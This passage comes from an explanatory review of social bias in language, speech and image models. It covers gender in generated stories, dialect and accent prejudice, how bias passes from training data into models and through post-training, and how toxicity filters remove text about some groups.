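Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to use neutral wording as a safeguard against gender bias. Part of their evidence is that models from the same company behaved differently. GPT-4o made 40.2% of its animals masculine, and GPT-5.1 made 65.2%. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may also differ in their pretraining data and design. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher, calls deliberate neutrality a hypothesis and says of the mostly proprietary models that "we can only poke at them from the outside."

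Pretraining text could explain much of the pattern. Walsh's earlier analysis of 300 popular children's books found that most of the common animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male over 90% of the time. Outside fiction, people often call animals "it", so a model could learn both habits without any safeguard from developers. Birds are harder to explain this way because they were slightly more often female in the children's books, but the models made 96% of them neutral. The models may still have followed ordinary writing about birds instead of a developer's instruction.

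Finkley and colleagues tested only finished models. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would need to give the same story to one model before and after post-training. OLMo 3 would suit this test because it is open-source. Manna and colleagues made this kind of comparison for translation and found that instruction tuning reduced the masculine default by about ten points. If the same were true of stories, the shortage of female characters would come from pretraining, and post-training would reduce it. But translation and storytelling involve different choices, and Manna and colleagues couldn't determine which part of instruction tuning caused the reduction.

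## Dialects and accents

Dialect can act as a proxy for race. For example, someone who writes "He late again" may well speak African American English, a variety that many Black people in the United States and Canada use. It has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, one of which lets speakers leave out "is". Dialect remains in a text even after someone has deleted names, photographs and every mention of race.

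Language models encode the dialect of their input very reliably. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models the same reasoning problems in African American English and standard American English, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations at the point where it answered. The classifier identified each problem's dialect at least 99% of the time.

### How one variety becomes the standard

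A standard dialect is the one that governments and schools favour, which gives its speakers better chances in education and work. It is also the unmarked form, so people tend to call it "English" and give the other varieties longer names. Language models can disadvantage even widely respected varieties. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?*, examine how these models came to favour American over British English, and point to data collection methods and American dominance online. Many AI products offer "English (US)" as their main English setting.

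Dataset makers can turn such a preference into a measure of quality. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. OpenAI then favoured the web pages that most resembled the reference texts. If a dialect is rare in the reference texts and common on ordinary pages, the classifier can learn to treat its grammar as a sign of low quality, even if nobody writes a rule against it.

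In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and more educated areas. School newspapers make a good test because the writers are about the same age and write the same kind of text. But the test doesn't isolate dialect, since schools also differ in what their pupils write about and how much the articles are edited. The researchers conclude that every quality filter reflects some belief about whose language is good, whether or not its makers have thought about it.

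### African American English in pretraining

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens, based on which strings of letters were common in a sample of text. "Building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" becomes three. Yang found that African American English took an average of about 70 more tokens per 1,000 words than the same content in standard English. That makes it slightly more expensive to process, because companies usually charge by the token. However, Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than standard American English.

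The models also solved fewer problems when the text was in African American English. The gap appeared in every model family Yang tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To test whether the tokenizer caused the gap, Yang split the problems into single characters for nine smaller models. The gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so changing how a trained model splits text is not a reliable fix. A model trained on single characters from the start might behave differently.

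The models were also worse at predicting African American English. Their prediction error per token was about 0.56 higher on average, on a logarithmic scale, which means they gave the correct next token roughly 1.75 times as much probability in the standard version.

The models did worse on African American English than on garbled standard English. To check whether any unusual spelling would cause the same difficulty, Yang damaged the standard text, for example by deleting 15% of its characters, and also translated it into other languages. These changes lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 percentage points, while switching to African American English lowered it by 3.09.

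Another of Yang's results can't establish that models have particular difficulty learning from this dialect, because the measure used evidently responds strongly to spelling. During training, each text changes a model's internal numbers slightly. Yang compared the changes that different texts would cause, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57, while the same problem in two dialects scored only 0.35. But standard text scored about the same, 0.36, against a copy of itself with 15% of the characters deleted.

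A shortage of African American English in the pretraining data would explain much of this, which would make it representation bias. However, Yang didn't train any models and so couldn't test what adding more of the dialect to the data would do.

### From offensive tweets to reward scores

More text in a dialect won't help if its labels are biased. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators in several widely used datasets tended to rate tweets in African American English as more toxic. Models trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in. The original labels therefore partly reflected the annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, note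 that people who don't speak African American English often perceive it as obscene.

Mire and colleagues tested for a similar bias in 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. They took 1,843 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer, and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better answer, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

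In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. With the standard text, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. When the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model scored the answer with the PIN higher. A chatbot trained on such scores could become less safe for people who write in this dialect.

The researchers also compared scores for the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 reward models scored the standard version higher, with medium to large effect sizes (0.44 to 1.03). But translation by rule can produce odd sentences. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated text produced by one of the two sets of rules at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the lower scores may partly reflect awkward writing.

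Mire and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, that people had written and translated. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test has its own weakness, because reward models normally score replies to a prompt, which the tweets weren't.

Yang's results for ten other reward models were also mixed. When Yang changed only the dialect of the question, most of the models scored the same answer differently, but the difference was small and depended on the subject. On average, they gave higher scores when problems about algorithms were in standard English and when problems about logic and planning were in African American English. Reward models seem to be less accurate on text in African American English, but there is no good evidence yet that they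 generally give lower scores to the dialect as people actually write it.

### The matched-guise method

A model can understand a dialect perfectly and still associate its speakers with bad qualities. Sociolinguists developed the matched-guise technique in the 1960s to test for such associations in people. They played recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents or languages and asked listeners to rate the speaker. The listeners usually thought they were hearing different people, so any difference in their ratings came from the accent or language.

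Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this method for language models. The journal *Nature* published a later version of the work. They gave a model a text in African American English, gave it the standard version separately, and each time asked what the writer was like. The strength of a model's association between a trait and the dialect can be written as

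*association = average of log [ P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | standard English) ]*

*P* is the probability the model gives a word such as "lazy" after the text. If that probability is 3% after the first version and 2% after the second, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is about 0.4. The model links the trait with African American English if the average over many pairs of texts is positive, and with standard English if it is negative.

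The models also matched speakers of African American English with significantly less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary murder case, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. No prompt mentioned race. Courts don't sentence people this way, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm such models do, but it shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision about someone.

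Hofmann and colleagues distinguish covert prejudice, which dialect triggers, from overt prejudice, which appears when a prompt names a racial group. Training on human feedback reduced overt but not covert prejudice. This is probably because the people who rate answers can easily recognise an insulting remark about Black people and mark it down, but rarely see how a model answers the same request in two dialects. Larger models had no less covert prejudice than smaller ones.

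### Tests of newer models

Later studies suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those in Hofmann's study. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, gave a social media post the same sentiment label in African American English and in standard English. Because translation can change a post's meaning, the researchers also translated each standard version back into African American English and kept only the posts for which a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. Even among these, the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of posts, depending on the model. These figures include any changes in which a model rated the African American English version as more positive.

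The wording of the task also affects how much dialect bias a model shows. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of matched tweets, either one at a time or together. The bias was greater when they rated the writers together. An employer may therefore get more biased results by asking a model to rank applicants against one another than by having it score each application separately.

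Dialect bias also occurs in languages other than English and against groups not defined by race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and that the same bias appeared in the models' decisions. The bias was stronger when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse pattern for race, with more prejudice when the prompt didn't name the group. Perhaps the patterns differ because developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about German dialects.

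Studies that look only at African American English can't easily separate prejudice against a race from prejudice against a low-status way of speaking. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, in a study described in Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). A model biased only against low-status speech should treat the standard variety better than the pidgin, although both suggest a Nigerian writer.

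Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten open-weight models then assessed the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, producing over half a million scores for words such as "reliable" and "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Sentences with the same meaning can still differ in how formal or friendly they sound, and a model may respond to that as well, so Orji's claim that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else" is a little too strong.

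Developers who check for bias only by changing names could miss bias against dialects. In a study reported by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and the models rated women and people of colour more favourably than white men. The same models could still mark down applicants who write in African American English.

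### Accents in speech

Speech software has to handle accents as well as dialects. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes companies that transcribe job interviews and score the answers for clarity or keywords, schools that use speech software for reading tests, and doctors who use software to take notes during appointments. Major speech recognition systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. An applicant can therefore give a good answer and get a low score because the program transcribed it badly.

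Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 prominent systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings of English accents, and they dispute the common assumption among developers that bigger and better systems will eliminate accent bias. Roll and Graham, in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English. As the models grew and became better at transcribing native speakers, the relative disadvantage of second-language speakers increased.

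The relative gap between two groups can grow even when error rates fall for both. Suppose an old system gets 10% of native speakers' words wrong and 20% of learners' words, and a new one gets 4% and 12% wrong. The difference has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 8, but learners' error rate has gone from twice that of native speakers to three times. A learner who needs an accurate medical record is better off with the new system. Whether a learner competing for a job is better off depends on how the program turns errors into scores.

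Some newer models reply directly to speech, without a separate transcript. The evidence on these is less worrying, though also less settled. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three such models with six accents. Replies to speakers with an Eastern European accent did worst in head-to-head comparisons, winning 31.6% of them. But when 18 people rated the replies for helpfulness, their ratings did not differ significantly between accents, and in 88% of comparisons the replies were equally respectful.

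How much a model's responses vary with a speaker's accent seems to depend on the task. In *VIBE* (2026), which used recordings of real speakers, responses varied most when people asked for advice and least when the models reviewed job candidates. A second set of recordings showed the same pattern, though it included only 24 speakers. Different responses aren't necessarily worse, but a model that gives different advice to people with different accents may lead them to make different life choices.

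Things other than accent can also sway these models. Wei and colleagues (2026) found that nine of them were highly sensitive to the language of a question and the order of the possible answers, but fairly robust to demographic factors such as the speaker's gender. Tests for accent bias should therefore keep the order of the answers fixed, or shuffle it the same way for every speaker.

### Should models prefer standard English?

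Some would say that a preference for standard English is acceptable because users and employers share it, and there is evidence that they do. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that most hiring studies have found that when two candidates are equally qualified, the one with the standard accent typically gets the job.

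The chatbot study is a good reason for models to reply in standard English unless someone asks for something else. People may find it false or mocking when a company's product imitates their dialect. Mire and colleagues also warn of cultural appropriation and note that speakers differ in what they want. Reward models that favour standard replies could therefore match what many users would choose, but developers should ask those users before assuming this.

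Users who prefer a chatbot to write in standard English still want correct answers when they ask questions in African American English, so their preference does not justify the chatbot understanding some users less well. Mire and colleagues cite other studies that found speakers of the dialect were frustrated by having to switch to standard English to get good results from language software.

Employers' preferences are an even worse guide. If candidates are equally qualified, preferring a standard accent is a bias, and a model that learns it repeats the mistake of the lender whose software imitates past loan officers. Employers may not prefer standard speech consistently, either. In a study by the Australian National University, 153 professionals listened to 30 voices and rated how employable each speaker sounded. Accent affected only the women's ratings. Women with Anglo accents scored highest,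 above the Anglo men, and women with other accents scored lowest. A model that matched these listeners would penalise non-Anglo accents only in women.

Some jobs, such as editing official documents, require standard English, and employers can test for this directly with an editing exercise. Many people who speak another dialect at home also write standard English well, so an employer who screens out applicants because their accent or a casual message received a low score may reject someone who would have passed the exercise.

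## How much bias a model takes from its data

Text and pictures contain stereotypes, and people add more when they choose labels and categories. To determine how much of a finished model's bias comes from its data, we would also need to know how much that bias would change if developers changed only the data.

Most researchers have tested whether bias in the data and bias in the model go together, which is easier than showing that one causes the other. For example, they check whether a model links a job more strongly with women when more of the people doing that job in its data are women. A correlation like this is useful, but the model's bias may come from some other feature of the data or from a second dataset. Researchers get better evidence from an intervention, in which they edit the data, train the model again and see what changes.

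Bias amplification, where a model's output is more skewed than its training data, is separate from how much bias the model takes from that data. A model might copy a 75% majority exactly or turn it into 90%, and in either case different data would probably have led to different output.

### What 200 million labelled people predict

The largest study of the correlation uses LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures that developers use to train image models. Earlier researchers labelled the people in only parts of it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to draw a box around each person it could find, then labelled the perceived gender and race of the people in the 199,931,986 boxes that were large enough to judge. In a check of 648 images, the software never labelled a man as a woman or the reverse, though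 it sometimes assigned a gender where human raters thought the picture unclear. The race labels are less reliable because people often disagree about them.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times the share that showed Black people, the next largest group. The software could not assign a race in more than half of the boxes.

Words related to crime were also spread unevenly across the captions. Men appeared in pictures with such captions 57% more often than their overall share would predict, Black people 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often, or about three times as often as expected. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. A caption about a crime may describe a victim or a police officer, so these figures don't show how often captions accused the person pictured. But a model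 that learns which words and faces go together may not distinguish the accused from victims or police.

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well such imbalances predict a model's gender bias. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that included it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured which way the models leaned. For CLIP, they compared the word's embedding with pictures of women and pictures of men. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they made 100 pictures for each word and counted the women. Finally, they fitted a straight line:

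*model's lean = a + b × share of women in the data*

The usual measure of how well such a line fits is R², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. It was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which photographs represented men and women, and 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarize this by saying the line predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

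R² only describes differences between words, so this result does not mean that 60–70% of the bias comes from the data. Suppose women appear in 20% of a dataset's pictures of pilots, 50% of its pictures of teachers and 80% of its pictures of nurses, and a generator draws women in 10%, 40% and 70% of its pictures of those jobs. A line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, yet the generator's share of women is 10 percentage points below the dataset's in every job.

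The remaining 30–40% doesn't measure what the model adds either, because much of it could still come from the data. Some of it is noise, since with only 100 pictures per word, chance alone can easily move a generator's share of women by five percentage points. Some of it reflects a relationship that isn't a straight line, since fitting curves raised R² by one to three points. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had also learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that may have a slightly different mix of people. A word can also pick up a gender skew indirectly, as "pilot" might through its association with cockpits, and a count of pilots would miss this. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

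Yahia and colleagues found a similar correlation in language models. Their tests use pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and record which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models tended to be more strongly biased toward the stereotype when its words appeared together unusually often in the training text. This correlation was absent before training but consistently present from step 2,000 onwards, when the models were also rapidly getting better at predicting text. The timing suggests that models learn stereotypes much as they learn other word associations.

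### Changing the data and training again

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) directly tested how training data affects a model. They used OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers released its training text in order, along with versions of the model saved at different points in training. Researchers can therefore go back to a saved version, edit the text that came next and repeat that part of the training.

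WinoBias is a test of gender bias in which a model has to say which of two workers a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and a matching sentence has "he" instead. The bias gap is the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the correct worker's job, minus its accuracy when the pronoun doesn't.

Nadkarni and colleagues searched the next stretch of text for documents that mentioned professions for which the model showed a gap. In those documents, they changed "he" to "she" for jobs stereotyped as male and "she" to "he" for jobs stereotyped as female. The edits affected between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the text.

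After this training, the gap was smaller than in models retrained on the original text, both for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and for both sets of jobs. The gap shrank more in the smaller model, which had started out more biased. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that pronouns near the names of professions are one cause of the bias but not the only one.

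This is good evidence of a cause, but it doesn't show how biased a fully trained model would be if all its text had been edited. The edited stretch lasted 150 steps for the larger model and 500 for the smaller, which is less than 0.03% of the smaller model's pretraining. It also came early, when Yahia and colleagues found that the same model's bias was rising fastest. The model might relearn the stereotype from the unedited text that follows. Or editing all the text might have a much larger effect, since the model had already trained on thousands of steps of ordinary text before the experiment began. An earlier experiment on the Pythia models swapped pronouns late in pretraining and also reduced gender bias, so the effect isn't confined to the first steps.

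The test was also small, with 18 to 91 pairs of sentences in each comparison, all chosen because the model had shown bias on them. That choice exaggerates the starting gap, but it can't easily explain the reduction, because Nadkarni and colleagues used the same pairs to test the models retrained on the original text.

The researchers ran a parallel experiment with facts, which helps explain why pronouns might be only part of the cause. A model can learn that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both. When they replaced such documents, the models learned fewer facts but still did far better than a program that always gave the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, the models learned none of the facts they would otherwise have learned. So a model can apparently learn a link between two words partly from text in which they never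 appear together. If the same is true of "nurse" and "she", counting or editing the documents that contain both will miss some of the bias.

Developers rarely edit pronouns. They more often choose between whole collections of text, which seems to affect bias less. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each trained on a different mix of data with all other settings the same. On StereoSet, one of their tests, a score of 50% means no overall preference for stereotypes. A model trained on the Dolma collection scored 60.97%, and one trained on the DCLM collection scored 61.92%. A model trained on a mix that was three quarters DCLM scored 63.49%, higher than either. If a model's bias were an average of the bias in its sources, this model would have scored between the other two.

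Some of the difference in measured bias between models may be chance. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random settings, the StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. On a second test, the overall scores varied by 3.94 points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. Training one model per recipe is therefore not enough to tell whether a small difference comes from the data.

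The recipes draw largely on the same kind of web text, so they probably contain much the same stereotypes. The similar scores therefore don't show that data have little effect on bias.

### When models depart from their data

The words "I have become a student" don't reveal the speaker's gender in English. In Italian, "become" is *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man, so a translator has to choose. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate recorded English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. All the models had learned from the same public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form of a word appeared in training and compare that with the models' choices.

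A model that copied how often each word was feminine or masculine in its training data would use the feminine mainly for words that were mostly feminine there. The more accurate of the two designs tested showed this pattern only slightly. In Spanish, it chose the feminine for 52% of the words that were mostly feminine in training and for 44% of those that were mostly masculine. The difference was similar in Italian and larger in French, at 58% and 41%, although few of the words in any of the languages were mostly feminine.

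The model used the speaker's voice to choose the gender of its translation. When Conti and colleagues blanked out the parts of a recording that seemed to matter most, often the word "I", the gender flipped in 37% to 47% of cases.

This shows that clear information in the input can override what a model learned from its data, but the data still influenced the model. When the researchers ran it without the sound, it could rely only on what it had learned about the language it was translating into. The masculine form then got an average of 74% to 81% of the probability shared between the two forms, depending on the language. In the training data, the masculine share for the same words averaged 68% to 71%. The model had learned that masculine forms are generally more common, and had exaggerated the difference.

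The second design learned from the same dataset, and without sound it leaned less towards the masculine, at 63% to 64%. But it made less use of the voice, so its translations were worse for women. It used the right form for 39% to 50% of the feminine words, compared with 77% to 81% for the first design. The two designs were not trained in exactly the same way, because the first handled several languages in one model and the second used a separate model for each. Still, a model's design can evidently make a large difference to how much of the skew in its data reaches its users. Conti and colleagues chose these models because their training data are public, but the models are small, so the results may not hold for the much larger systems in use today.

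### Why 12.57 became 4.35

Amplification seems puzzling at first, because training rewards a model for matching its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated it in Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, they compared *G*, the percentage of women in the generated pictures, with *T*, the percentage of women in the training pictures:

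*amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|*

The upright bars mean that the size of each difference counts, regardless of its direction. Suppose women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of the engineers the model draws. The output is 40 points from an even split and the data are 25 points from it, so the model has amplified the bias by 15 points.

Seshadri and colleagues did this for 62 occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". On average, the model appeared to amplify bias by 12.57 percentage points. But they noticed that more than half of the training captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did.

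A training set might contain 1,000 pictures of engineers. Half have captions that give the engineer's gender, and 40% of those engineers are women. The other half have captions that don't, and 10% of those engineers are women. A prompt for "an engineer" doesn't specify a gender either, so the fair comparison is with the second half. If the model draws women 10% of the time, it has matched those pictures and hasn't amplified their bias, even though women make up 25% of the full set.

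The two halves differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as with "male nurse". In the real data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. When Seshadri and colleagues excluded captions with gender words, the average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 8.66.

Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. Captions that mentioned a "president" were often about the head of a company or a club, while the model tended to draw national leaders. Choosing the captions that most resembled the prompts lowered the estimate to 6.76 points, and also leaving out gender words lowered it to 4.35. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, the estimate fell to 0.68 points.

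Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from an unfair comparison. Some of it may be real, since the estimate was still clearly above zero for two of the four prompts. The estimate ranged from 1.11 points for one prompt to 8.72 for another, so it depends heavily on small changes in wording. Stable Diffusion also interprets prompts with part of a CLIP model whose training data are not public, so researchers can't compare Stable Diffusion's output with those data.

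None of this helps a user who asks for an engineer and gets nine men out of ten, but it does change what developers should fix. If the model is copying its data faithfully, they could rewrite the captions to look more like what users type, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

Claims about language models need similar care. *How far can bias go?* (2024) traced bias from pretraining text into finished models and reported that the models amplified imbalances in the text. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead compared the places models associate with men and women against real-world data, and found much stronger associations than the few available statistics would justify. However, in their main test they asked models whether men or women were "more likely" to be found in a place. Even a perfectly informed model would name the majority every time, turning 60% into 100%, like the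 translator that calls every nurse "she".

### Whether bias survives later training

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model before anyone uses it. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Under the bias transfer hypothesis, social biases from pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If this is right, removing bias from one pretrained model would improve every system built on it.

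Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce it afterwards. Choosing the fine-tuning data more carefully was more promising. But simply changing how often words appeared together in that data was ineffective if the model had been pretrained, so pretraining still mattered.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), an earlier study, reported a more encouraging result: a correction made before fine-tuning could reduce bias in the later model. The study covered four tasks, including detecting hate speech and guessing people's occupations from short biographies. The correction was itself a round of fine-tuning on one or more tasks, so it may have carried over because it resembled the later training.

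Many people now adapt a model just by writing instructions in a prompt. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* notes that earlier work on whether a pre-trained model's bias carries over to its adapted version mostly studied fine-tuned models of an older type, which fill in missing words. It found that bias does carry over when people adapt newer models, such as Mistral, with prompts. This makes sense because a prompt, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the model's parameters.

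Chatbots also go through post-training, and Yahia and colleagues found that bias stays largely stable through this stage. They looked more closely at three small models before and after it. The preference for stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. Stereotypes about race weakened slightly in all three. On average, the models preferred stereotypes about gender most strongly, then professions, then race, and post-training didn't change that order.

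They also looked inside the models by scrambling the representation of the group that a sentence mentioned, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the original activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, one point at a time to see where the preference came back. Activations copied from the model before post-training restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own. Post-training had apparently left the internal basis of the stereotype mostly intact.

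But these tests measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and people don't use chatbots that way. A chatbot can learn to give a neutral answer while the stereotyped sentence remains more probable. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against African American English that persisted after training on human feedback, which is a reason to take the hidden preference seriously.

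*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined what gender models assign to people when a prompt gives only facts such as their occupation. Post-training made the models choose women more often across occupations, but the base model's stereotypes about occupations remained. For example, the share of women might rise from 10% to 25% among a model's engineers and from 75% to 90% among its nurses, leaving the gap between the two jobs at 65 points. The shift may not extend to every kind of writing, since recent models put few female characters in animal stories.

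Su and colleagues found a similar pattern in how models link places with genders. Instruction tuning improved women's representation in some places, but the model's main pairings barely changed. Two reward models also linked kitchens with women and garages with men, so training a chatbot with them could reinforce those links. Su and colleagues used different models and text for different stages, and they accept that their results show general trends rather than causes.

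They found that the task affects how much of this bias appears. When they asked three models to describe the typical users of places such as beauty salons and sports fields, the models mostly avoided mentioning gender. When the same models advised an imaginary planning committee on what to build, they justified their advice with links between gender and places in 52.5% to 94.5% of cases. The prompts stated whether the community was mostly male or mostly female, which invited such reasoning. Even so, a developer who had tested only the descriptions would have overestimated how neutral the models were.

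Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining to reduce bias effectively. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they tested ordinary post-training, not methods designed to remove bias. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) compared several such methods. Training a model to prefer an unbiased answer to a biased one usually reduced bias more than training it on good answers alone, and neither harmed the model's general abilities much. One method that directly edited the model's parameters reduced bias further but made the model less capable.

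### Training on other models' output

Developers increasingly train models on text and pictures that other models produced. If each model exaggerates the bias in its data, the bias could grow from one generation to the next.

Suppose women make up 25% of the engineers in the original pictures, and every model draws women only four fifths as often as they appear in its data. The first model draws 20% women. If each later model is trained only on the previous one's pictures, the second draws 16% and the fifth about 8%. If half of each new dataset is original pictures instead, the share falls more slowly and settles at just under 17%. Keeping plenty of human-made data therefore limits the decline, at least in this simple case.

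The share of women can fall even if no model exaggerates the bias in its data. In the earlier example, women were 25% of all the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those whose captions didn't give a gender. If people type "an engineer" and post the results online, only 10% of the new pictures will show women, because hardly anyone has asked for a female engineer. A model that reproduces the proportions in those pictures will also draw women 10% of the time, so the share falls only once. Developers could avoid this by asking for men and women equally often when they generate training pictures.

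Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that a model can also pick up a bias against a social group from another model's text, even when that text never mentions the group. Counting how often words appear together would not reveal this kind of bias.

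## Filtering and rebalancing training data

Models learn many stereotypes from their training data, so an obvious remedy is to change the data before training. Developers can remove some documents, give others more weight, or add and rewrite text. But most filters are built to remove pornography and abuse, and they can also remove text about some social groups.

### How filters choose what to remove

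A word-list filter removes any sentence or document that contains a banned term. Google researchers used a list of mostly sexual words, published by the stock-photo company Shutterstock, to clean C4, a large collection of web text for training language models.

To build a classifier filter, people label some texts as toxic or harmless, and developers train a classifier on those labels. The classifier then scores each new text, often between 0 and 1, and developers remove any text that scores above a threshold. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used a threshold of 0.25 in its tests, while *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) used 0.8 for two other classifiers. A lower threshold catches more toxic text but also removes more harmless text.

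Filters based on word lists ignore context. "Sex" appears in pornography, in advice on contraception and in articles about same-sex marriage, and a filter that bans the word removes all three. Sex education and queer writing often use such words, so these filters remove this material disproportionately. Jesse Dodge and colleagues documented this problem in 2021, as Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) note in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Lists of slurs have similar faults. When Stranisci and Hardmeier searched web pages for terms from one such list, Hatebase, the five most frequent matches included "slave", "dykes" and "married to". Histories of slavery use the first, some lesbians use the second for themselves, and the third isn't a slur.

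A word list also misses harmful text that contains none of the listed words. In the 2026 study, an advert for sexual webcam shows passed two word lists and two classifiers. Classifiers can use context, but they make odd mistakes too, and one flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart.

Even a fairly accurate classifier removes mostly harmless text when toxic text is rare. Suppose 10,000 pages in a million are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It removes 9,000 toxic pages and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 85% of what it removes is harmless. These mistakes matter mainly because they fall unevenly across subjects and kinds of writers. For example, annotators have tended to rate tweets in African American English as more toxic, and a classifier trained on their labels will repeat the error.

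### Who gets filtered out

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filters described there into eight types. Besides word lists and toxicity classifiers, some developers blocked whole websites. Others kept only pages that resembled a trusted source such as Wikipedia, which can also disadvantage dialects. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no description of a filter for harmful text.

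They then tried seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They matched names on the pages with a database of people's gender and origin, and measured what share of each group's mentions each filter removed. Their "postcolonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
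|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

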